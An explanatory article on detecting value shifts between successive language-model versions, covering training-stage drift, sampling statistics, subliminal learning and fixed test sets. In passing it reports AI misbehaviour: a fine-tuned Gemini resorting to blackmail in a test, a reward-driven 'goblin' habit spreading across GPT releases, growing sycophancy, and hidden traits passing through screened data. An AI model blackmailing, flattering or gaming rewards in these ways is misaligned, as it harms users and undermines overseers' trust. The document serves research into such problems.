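# Detecting value shifts between successive model versions

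## Values, model versions and what counts as a shift

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The companies that run chatbots replace the models behind them every few months. Each replacement is a new version, a released or candidate model that succeeds an earlier one in the same line, as GPT-5.5 succeeded GPT-5.4. A dated copy of a version is called a snapshot. Developers usually announce what a new version does better at coding or mathematics. The new version may also give different advice from the previous one on whether to report a colleague or move an elderly parent into a home, and the developer may have neither planned nor noticed the change.

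A value shift is a change between versions in how often a model takes a given side on questions or choices that call for a value judgment. A changed pattern of answers to "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" is a value shift. If the answer to a factual question such as "How many people immigrated last year?" changes, that is a matter of accuracy. "Value" here refers to a regularity in what the model writes and does, which people can count, and implies nothing about whether the model has convictions.

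### How developers make a version

Most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published everything that went into its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The first stage uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), much of it from crawled web pages and academic papers. It teaches the model to continue text of any kind, so at that point the model will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a recipe.

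Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models was trained on about 2.27 million of these. In preference optimization, developers supply two answers to the same prompt and train the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Olmo 3 had 200,000 of these pairs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training rewards those that a checking program or a judging model scores well.

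Other models wrote nearly all of the example answers. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote most of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. In the preference pairs, a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. These answers are model-written training data, a term for example answers, ratings or documents that one model writes and developers use to train another. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the computing time used to generate this data for the Olmo 3 family at about 4.9 million hours on GPUs, the kind of chip that runs such models.

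A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's leanings. To limit this, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values too heavily. That kind of filter works only for leanings somebody has thought of in advance.

When a company trains a model on the output of its earlier models, habits can pass from one version to the next. In presenting the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic explains that Claude produces conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows habits passing between Gemini models. The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash after its initial training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo collection, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model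 doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Those two habits did not persist when the researchers used the original Olmo answers to the same prompts.

### Expressed and enacted values

Expressed values are the values a model states, or the stances it takes, when someone asks. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and the model answers that honesty comes first, it has expressed a value. Enacted values are the values a model's choices show while it does a task or helps a user. If the same model drafts a job reference for a likeable former employee and leaves out the missed deadlines the user mentioned, it has put something else ahead of honesty.

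The values a model states and the values its choices reflect differ enough to matter when comparing versions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values, from security to benevolence. The models then chose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each option matched one of the ten values. The correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its profile of choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants. Picking one of four options differs from carrying out a task, so the correlation may be different for a model at work. Still, the results mean that a version can keep its stated values and change its choices, or the reverse, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

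### A value as a distribution over answers

Chatbots normally choose each word by chance from the likely candidates, so the same question asked five times can get five different answers. Suppose one version supports a proposal in 40% of its answers and its successor in 55%. Someone who compares a single answer from each will see a shift toward support 33% of the time, a shift away from it 18% of the time, and no change 49% of the time. A value therefore has to be treated as a distribution over many answers to several questions on the same topic.

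Averaging a version's answers into a single number would also hide how much they vary. A version that argues for a policy in half its answers and against it in the other half would get the same middling score as one that always declines to take a side. The amount of variation seems to change between generations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the value distributions of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families went from scattered in early generations to tightly clustered in recent ones.

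The definition that serves best for comparing versions comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of supporting, staying neutral or opposing:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model, T is the topic, X_T is the set of questions on that topic, y is an answer the model generates to question x, and s is one of the three stances. The probability p comes from a grader, a model or program that scores another model's answers. For each answer, the grader assigns a probability to each of the three stances, so a weak endorsement counts for less than a strong one.

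In an invented example, each model version answers four questions about nuclear power five times each. For the first question, the grader gives the older version's five answers support probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.40. Each cell in the table lists the averages for support, neutral and oppose, in that order, calculated the same way.

| Question | Older version | Newer version |
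|---|---|---|
| Should the country build new reactors? | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| Should old plants stay open longer? | 0.20 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 |
| Should taxpayers subsidize nuclear power? | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 |
| Should my town accept a reactor nearby? | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| **Value on the topic** | **0.25 / 0.60 / 0.15** | **0.35 / 0.45 / 0.20** |

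Drift magnitude is the newer figure minus the older one, for each stance: +0.10 for support, −0.15 for neutral and +0.05 for oppose. The three always sum to zero. The newer version takes sides more often, mostly in favor. The topic average also hides a movement in the other direction, since on the reactor near the user's town opposition rose from 0.30 to 0.50. (With so few answers, all of this could be chance.)

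Bhatia and colleagues compute drift magnitude between the start and end of a training stage, but the same subtraction works equally well for two released versions. Their other measure, drift time, is the fraction of a stage's training steps that pass before a stance's probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If a stage lasts 5,000 steps, and the probability of support peaks at 0.37 (interval 0.34 to 0.40) and first reaches 0.34 at step 500, the drift time is 0.10. Developers can use drift time to decide which part of training to examine, but outsiders who have only the finished versions cannot calculate it, because it requires copies of the model saved during training.

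### What moved the values in training

Bhatia and colleagues applied these measures to four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o graded the stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its grades by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded 25,000 answers and gave the same label about 93% of the time.

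Supervised fine-tuning set most of the values, and did so early. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of short instructions with model-written answers, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and that of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts match the most common stance in each dataset. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive.

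Nobody assembled WildChat or Alpaca to teach opinions about immigration. The answers in both came from earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 for WildChat and text-davinci-003 for Alpaca, so the experiment also shows how an older model's leanings reach a newer one. It shows, too, how easily a measured value can reflect something else. The researchers sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals to engage and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* reports a similar confound in a different test, where many leading models' value rankings tracked how readily they refuse in general. A rise in neutrality between two versions may therefore just mean that the newer one declines more questions.

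Standard preference optimization changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three algorithms. PPO trains a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. DPO trains directly on the pairs and measures changes relative to the starting model. SimPO doesn't use the starting model as a reference and instead sets a fixed target margin between preferred and rejected answers. With UltraFeedback, none of the three moved any stance on abortion by more than 0.13.

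The paper describes the drift from preference optimization as "minimal to no", but its own figures show more than that. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. For someone looking for small shifts between versions, a better reading is that preference optimization causes less drift than fine-tuning.

The proposed explanation is that chosen and rejected answers in these datasets express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one answer for a position and one against it for each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When the researchers swapped the labels, DPO raised opposition by 0.46. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO did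 not change it.

PPO did not keep values steady from every starting point. In the appendix results, it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 in models first trained on Alpaca. (The appendix prints identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so one set is probably a copying error.) The explanation still holds, because pairs with a real difference in values did shift the models. The size of the shift depended on the algorithm and on the earlier fine-tuning.

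Results from other models only partly agree. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* extends the finding to far larger models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with supervised fine-tuning alone behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. The researchers caution against assuming the same of other model families, and it does not hold for Olmo 3. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values rose during fine-tuning and fell again during preference optimization.

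Preference pairs can shift a model's values even when the paired responses don't openly disagree. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference optimization on pairs that looked innocuous. Pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues left aside, also affects values. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that saw extra text about well-behaved AI had low misalignment rates after post-training, whichever stage of training the text came in. On this evidence, developers need to check every stage of training for value shifts.

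### Sudden and slow, intended and unintended

A shift can happen all at once, as when a developer replaces one fine-tuning dataset with another, or build up over several releases. The best-documented slow case concerns a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look alarming at the time, and rose further with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and examples containing the words ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality but mentioned goblins even more often. A growing tendency to side with employers over employees could develop in the same way, and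 it would be harder to detect because there is no single word to search for.

A shift can be intended or unintended, whatever its speed. Developers change values on purpose, for instance to make a model refuse less, and some revise the written rules they train towards. Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended. But an intended change can also cause unintended ones. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, point out that values are interrelated, so training a model on one can alter its behavior on another, and that training on some values makes a model more sycophantic. A test that covers only the value the developer meant to change would miss these side effects.

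Detecting a value shift therefore means establishing how much the model's values have changed, from what baseline, and in which situations. The baseline is usually the previous version, though small shifts can add up unnoticed if nobody compares against earlier versions too. How large a shift must be to matter depends on the topic and on how many people use the model for advice.

The choice of situations to test is the easiest part to get wrong. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a test that never switched it on would have missed most of those mentions. Broad averages also hide differences. In the Reddit dilemmas that Huang and colleagues used, models from ten American and Chinese developers had ten-value profiles that correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair. Two successive versions of one model would almost certainly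 look identical by that measure.

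## Why reading samples of generated training data misses small shifts

Catching an unintended value shift takes the least effort before training, while the shift exists only in the data. A developer about to train a new version on model-written answers can ask someone to read a few hundred of them and look for problems. This catches obvious faults, such as answers in the wrong language or a rude tone throughout, but it is a poor way to find a small value shift. The reason depends on whether a few answers are bad or every answer is acceptable and only the mix of answers has changed.

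### A few bad answers in a large set

Suppose one answer in 1,000 encourages the user to do something cruel. Among the 2.27 million example answers that trained the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, that rate would mean about 2,270 cruel answers. Each answer that a reader picks at random has a 99.9% chance of being fine, so the chance that 200 of them are all fine is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

The reader sees nothing wrong 82% of the time. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad answer, the reader needs n answers, where

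$$0.999^{n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

For a rare fault, the number of answers a reader must check to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about 3 divided by the fault rate. By the same rule, a reader who finds no faults in 200 answers can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below 3/200, or 1.5%. In a set of 2.27 million answers, 1.5% would be about 34,000.

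Finding one bad answer doesn't establish a shift either, because the previous version's data may have contained just as many.

### Acceptable answers in changed proportions

Now suppose that 60% of the answers to political questions in the older version's data were neutral, and 57% are in the newer version's. A reader will find some answers that weigh both sides and some that take one, and the developer accepts both kinds. No answer is wrong, so there is nothing to flag. The mix still matters, since Bhatia and colleagues found that models drift towards the most common stance in their fine-tuning data. (How far a three-point change in the data would move the model is a separate question, and the answer depends on the rest of the training.)

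Only a count can reveal this kind of change, and chance affects every count. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of neutral answers in the two datasets, and suppose a reviewer labels n answers from each. The difference between the two observed shares varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The reviewer wants a low false alarm rate, the chance that a test reports a change when there is none. For a rate of 5%, the test should report a change only when the observed difference is larger than 1.96 standard errors. The reviewer also wants high power, the chance that the test reports a change of a given size when there is one. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors past the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. Setting the true difference equal to 1.96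 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a drop in neutral answers from 60% to 57% requires 7.85 × 0.4851 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 answers from each version. At a minute per answer, reading both sets would take 140 hours. A reviewer who reads 200 answers from each version has about a 9% chance of detecting the shift. About a quarter of the time, the newer sample will contain more neutral answers than the older one.

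Reviewers also mislabel answers. If they correctly label 80% of both neutral and non-neutral answers, the share they record as neutral is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the true share. A true 60% becomes 56%, and a true 57% becomes 54.2%. The three-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points, and detecting it takes about 12,000 answers per version. If reviewers label 92% correctly, it takes about 6,000 answers per version.

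| Fall in neutral answers | Answers per version, perfect labels | Answers per version, 80% correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 1,080 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 4,320 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,230 | 11,980 |
| 60% to 59% | 37,800 | 107,600 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the reading, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

### How reviewers' standards move

The formula can allow for reviewers' mistakes if they make them at the same rate on both datasets. But suppose they mistake 20% of opinionated answers for neutral ones in the older data and, a few months later, 27.5% in the newer data, while mistaking 20% of neutral answers for opinionated ones both times. If the true share of neutral answers falls from 60% to 57%, the share they record rises from 56% to 57.4%. Reading more answers would make them more confident that the share had risen when it had actually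 fallen.

Research on human judgment gives some reason to expect such errors, though most of it comes from tasks unlike reading training data. The best-established result is that people miss rare things. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when target prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

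Searching X-ray images for weapons differs from reading answers one at a time, so the 30% miss rate is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of how many bad answers data reviewers would miss. If reviewers did miss 30% of the bad answers they read, they would need to read about 4,300 answers instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite effect. Participants judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. In the study closest to data review, participants read 240 research proposals and decided which to allow. Once clearly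 unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed results from 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every dot and once without. When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. The proposed explanation is that people who get feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious, while people without it notice only that they keep answering "no" and loosen their standard. This loosening is also the less reliable of the two effects. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, it was weak and not statistically significant.

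Data reviewers seldom learn whether a label was right, so the more likely problem for them is that their idea of "opinionated" widens. As strongly opinionated answers became scarce, they would count milder ones as opinionated, which would hide the decline. But the experimenters cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% or 10%. A much smaller fall, from 60% to 57%, would hardly change anyone's idea of what neutral means. A bigger risk is that reviewers spend the months between two versions reading something else, such as a much more heated dataset, and come back with a different standard.

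A small study of people judging model outputs is closer to the task of reading training samples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes nine practitioners using a tool that helps people write automatic checks for model outputs. A model had picked out the well-known people and things named in 100 tweets, and the practitioners graded its outputs good or bad. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to do. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. One gave some outputs bad grades to stay consistent with earlier grades.

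This finding applies to data review better than the dot experiments do, because the participants read model-written text and decided what counted as acceptable. But the study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, and they made up their criteria as they went. Reviewers with a settled written guide should drift less. If reviewers do loosen a criterion halfway through the newer version's data, they will record a shift caused by their own change in standards.

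People can sometimes notice changes between model versions. Expert testers sensed that something was off in an update to GPT-4o, but they were using the trained model rather than reading its training data, and the change was in its general manner towards users.

### Traits that leave nothing to read

Even careful readers with fixed standards would miss a trait that passes from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported such transfer in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design and repeats it on three open-weight models.

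The experiment starts with a teacher, a model whose standing instructions tell it, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers. They filter out any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. A control student trains on numbers from a model without that instruction. Both students then answer questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

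Cloud and colleagues found that students of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models reliably picked up the teacher's preference. In the reproduction, the effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and it was stronger for politicians than for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on such numbers also made Qwen less likely to refuse questions about politicians, which it had previously refused 20% to 25% of the time. For some animals, students moved away from the teacher's preference.

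Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences written by a teacher model that prefers pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A human reviewer would not be able to tell the sequences apart by reading them.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a trait passes from teacher to student only if they share a base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning or instructions that set them apart. On their account, the teacher differs from the base by some small change. When a student that starts from the same base learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject, its parameters move partly in the direction of that change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes more specifically that the trait is a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that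 direction while generating the training data, the students no longer acquired the trait. A direction that represents "cats" in one model may represent nothing in another, which would explain why the base has to match.

Successive versions can easily meet this condition. If a developer builds two releases on the same pretrained model and uses the older release to write training data for the newer one, the teacher and student share a base. The risk is much smaller if the developer pretrains the new model from scratch.

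### The dispute over when it happens

Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions it can change the model in. In about 10,000 runs, they found that transfer was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters.

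They also found that the trait depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student, trained under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, 19.9% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT and 12.9% under an empty one. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Switching the add-on off at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

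In the main reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every rank, although the lowest ranks need larger adjustments. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

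Full fine-tuning needed more data. Fully fine-tuned students also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 different sequences, but not when trained on 10,000 sequences repeated up to 40 times. The suggested reason is that a model can memorize a small set, but as the set grows, adopting the tendency that produced it becomes simpler. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found that the effect persisted at high ranks. Training on 100,000 number sequences made the trait's answer about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256.

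So the claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artifact is wrong, and the amount of data it needs under full fine-tuning is well within what developers use. The finding about prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students under the same default prompt. They also reported each student at the learning rate that brought the trait out most, so their results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

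Both sides studied teachers that had simple, strong preferences and wrote all of the training data. A previous version that leans slightly one way on immigration, and wrote only part of a mixed dataset, is a much weaker source. It is unknown how much of that leaning would pass through unrelated text.

Ordinary answers can also carry a preference. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that is fond of the United Kingdom, for example, answers everyday instructions. Filters then remove every answer that mentions the country, with help from a model that knows what to look for. Students still pick up the preference, even when they come from other model families. Follow-up work that Feng and colleagues review found faint traces of the preference in this data, and people and models can often identify the preference by reading the data. It is therefore easier to detect here than in the number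 sequences, but filtering individual answers doesn't stop students from learning it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data that had passed safety screening still made a model misaligned.

Sometimes there is no text to review. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when one model judges another during reinforcement learning, the judge's traits can pass to the model in training through the scores it gives. The paper proposes testing the judge for a list of named traits and their opposites before training.

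### Better uses of reviewers' time

For each prompt, reviewers comparing two datasets should read two unlabeled answers in random order, one from each version's data, and say which takes a side more clearly. That way, any change in their standards during the work affects both versions equally. If the datasets use different prompts, the developer can have the older version answer the newer prompts.

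Reviewers should settle their criteria before they start grading. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first, and a practice batch like that lets reviewers resolve most of their doubts early. If they change a criterion later, they need to regrade the earlier answers. It also helps to mix in some answers they labeled for the previous comparison. If they called 56% of those answers neutral last time and 59% now, their standard has changed.

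In visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets. Only inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback worked. Developers could try the same for rare bad answers by inserting bursts of known bad answers into the samples and giving readers feedback, but they should expect more false alarms, as happened in the experiments.

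A blind comparison removes bias, but detecting a small shift still takes thousands of answers. A grader model can instead label the stance of every answer in both datasets. With a million answers per version, the smallest detectable change is about 0.2 percentage points by the sample-size formula. Sampling error is then so small that the grader's own errors become the main concern. If the newer version writes in a more confident tone, for instance, the grader may wrongly label its neutral answers as taking sides. Human labels on a few hundred answers from each version can help check that the grader errs equally often on both.

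A stance count covers only the topics that someone chose. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tried to find the topic itself. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the result over the dataset. Then they found the words closest to that average. For a dataset from a GPT-4.1 teacher that favored the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum".

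Averaging many answers can reveal a lean that is too small to see in any one of them. If the lean is a twentieth of the normal spread between answers, the average of 10,000 answers will be five standard errors from zero. When Jürß and Liò had clean answers from the same teacher model, a word related to the hidden preference was among the 20 closest words in 97% of cases, with a false positive rate of 7%. With clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method detects the topic but not the stance, so a dataset that argues for nuclear power could look much like one that argues against it. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every answer came from the biased teacher. For a developer comparing versions, the previous version's answers are the obvious reference.

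Checking the data cannot replace testing the trained model. Feng and colleagues found that the same dataset can transfer a trait strongly or hardly at all, depending on the training settings. A developer can fine-tune two copies of the same starting model, one on the newer version's data and one on the older version's as a control, like the control student in the subliminal learning experiments. Both copies should use the settings planned for the real run, and the developer can then compare their answers.

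The comparison should include some system prompts that resemble the training prompts and some that don't, given what Nief and colleagues found. It should also include everyday requests as well as direct questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when responding to everyday requests.

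## Building a fixed test and keeping it fixed

Comparing two trained versions works only if testers give both the same test. A fixed reference set is a collection of prompts, settings and scoring rules that testers keep the same for every version. Keeping the set unchanged is harder than writing it, because providers retire old models, withdraw settings and replace the models used for grading.

### Writing the test

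Testers start by choosing which values to cover, including several that the developer did not plan to change. Topics that users often ask for advice about should get the most prompts. Bhatia and colleagues' test used fifty questions per topic, which is a reasonable number to copy.

Testers can write the prompts or sample them from real conversations. A written prompt can isolate a single conflict, such as honesty against kindness, but the model may recognize it as a test and behave differently. Sampled prompts are closer to ordinary use, but many don't require a value judgment. Using both kinds shows whether a shift appears in each.

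Each question needs several wordings. Suppose the test asks only "Is it my place to tell my sister that her husband is lying?" A newer version that reacts differently to the phrase "my place" would seem to value honesty less. With five wordings, testers can see that the response changed for only one. *The Wording Effect* (2026) generated rewordings of mathematics and factual questions and checked each one before testing any models on it, because rewording a question can also change its correct answer. Value questions have no answer key, so a person should confirm that each rewording poses the same choice.

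The number of answers per prompt is partly a matter of arithmetic. If each version answers K prompts m times each, the average shift has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Km}}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true shift across prompts and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to one prompt. Take τ = 0.10 and σ² = 0.20, which is about right for a prompt that gets the same stance 72% of the time. With a budget of 1,000 answers per version, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for 1,000 prompts answered once, 2.1 for 200 prompts answered five times and 3.0 for 20 prompts answered 50 times. Five answers per prompt therefore cost almost no precision, and they give some idea of which prompts moved.

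Testers should also run the whole set twice on one version, because any difference between those two runs is noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran two unchanged models 20 or 30 times on each prompt, both at temperature 0.7 and at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words.

Before the first run, testers should randomly split the questions into a part they may publish and a part they keep private, with all wordings of a question in the same part. The private part helps them detect leaks later.

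### What to freeze besides the prompts

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists five factors that a score depends on: the system, the program that runs the test, the effort allowed for drawing out answers, the population sampled, and whether the test items were in the training data. According to the paper, current practice is to publish only the model and the score. A change in any factor other than the model can look like a value shift.

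| What to freeze | How a change could mislead |
|---|---|
| System prompt, even if it is empty | "Be concise" removes the caveats that made an answer neutral |
| Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort | A shorter limit cuts answers off before their conclusion |
| Tools, such as web search | The model quotes a news site instead of taking a stance |
| Answer parsing | A rule that looks for a letter reads "A common view is…" as option A |
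| Rule for unreadable answers | Counting them as "neutral" inflates neutrality |
| Grader, its instructions and its settings | A stricter instruction marks more answers as flattering |
| Order in which a grader sees two answers | The grader favors whichever comes first |

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that one recent grader, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. They also had pairs of graders debate before deciding, which appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 0.317. But their program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the raw text, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Testers should therefore save every raw answer and every raw grade.

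Some settings can't be held fixed because developers withdraw them. Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones for its Gemini models in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists all three as removed from the October 2026 version of its programming interface (API). A test that specifies temperature 0 can no longer run on that version. It is safer to use each model version's default settings from the start, collect several answers per prompt, and treat a change in the defaults as part of the new model version.

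Testers should keep the test in their own files, because a vendor can shut down the service that hosts it. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and its evaluation product, including the graders.

### Keeping earlier versions available

Testers can regrade an old version's stored answers, but they need the model itself to get answers to new prompts. Suppose users complain that the newest version always sides with employers, and the test has no questions about work. If the previous version is no longer available, testers can't find out whether it did the same.

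Hosted models often last between one and two years. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It will remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on December 11, 2026, 16 and 20 months after their respective snapshot dates. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It set Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement date as November 30, 2026, 14 months after its snapshot date. Models used as graders are also retired. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, which Bhatia and colleagues used to grade stances, from its API on January 14, 2027, though it may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

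Redirecting requests for a retired model to a newer one is worse for testing than returning an error, because testers may not notice the switch. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically routed Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so anyone who reran the old version through that API would be comparing 3.8 Flash with itself and would find no shift. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's documentation. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" also point to different models over time, so testers should request a dated snapshot or exact version where one is available. Comparing a few fresh answers with stored ones can also expose a switch, since versions usually differ in style even where their values match.

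In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights (the parameters) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. But preserving a model doesn't give outsiders access to it, and Anthropic says the cost of providing access grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. The one exception is Claude Opus 3, which remains available to paying users and, by request, on the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised this for other models.

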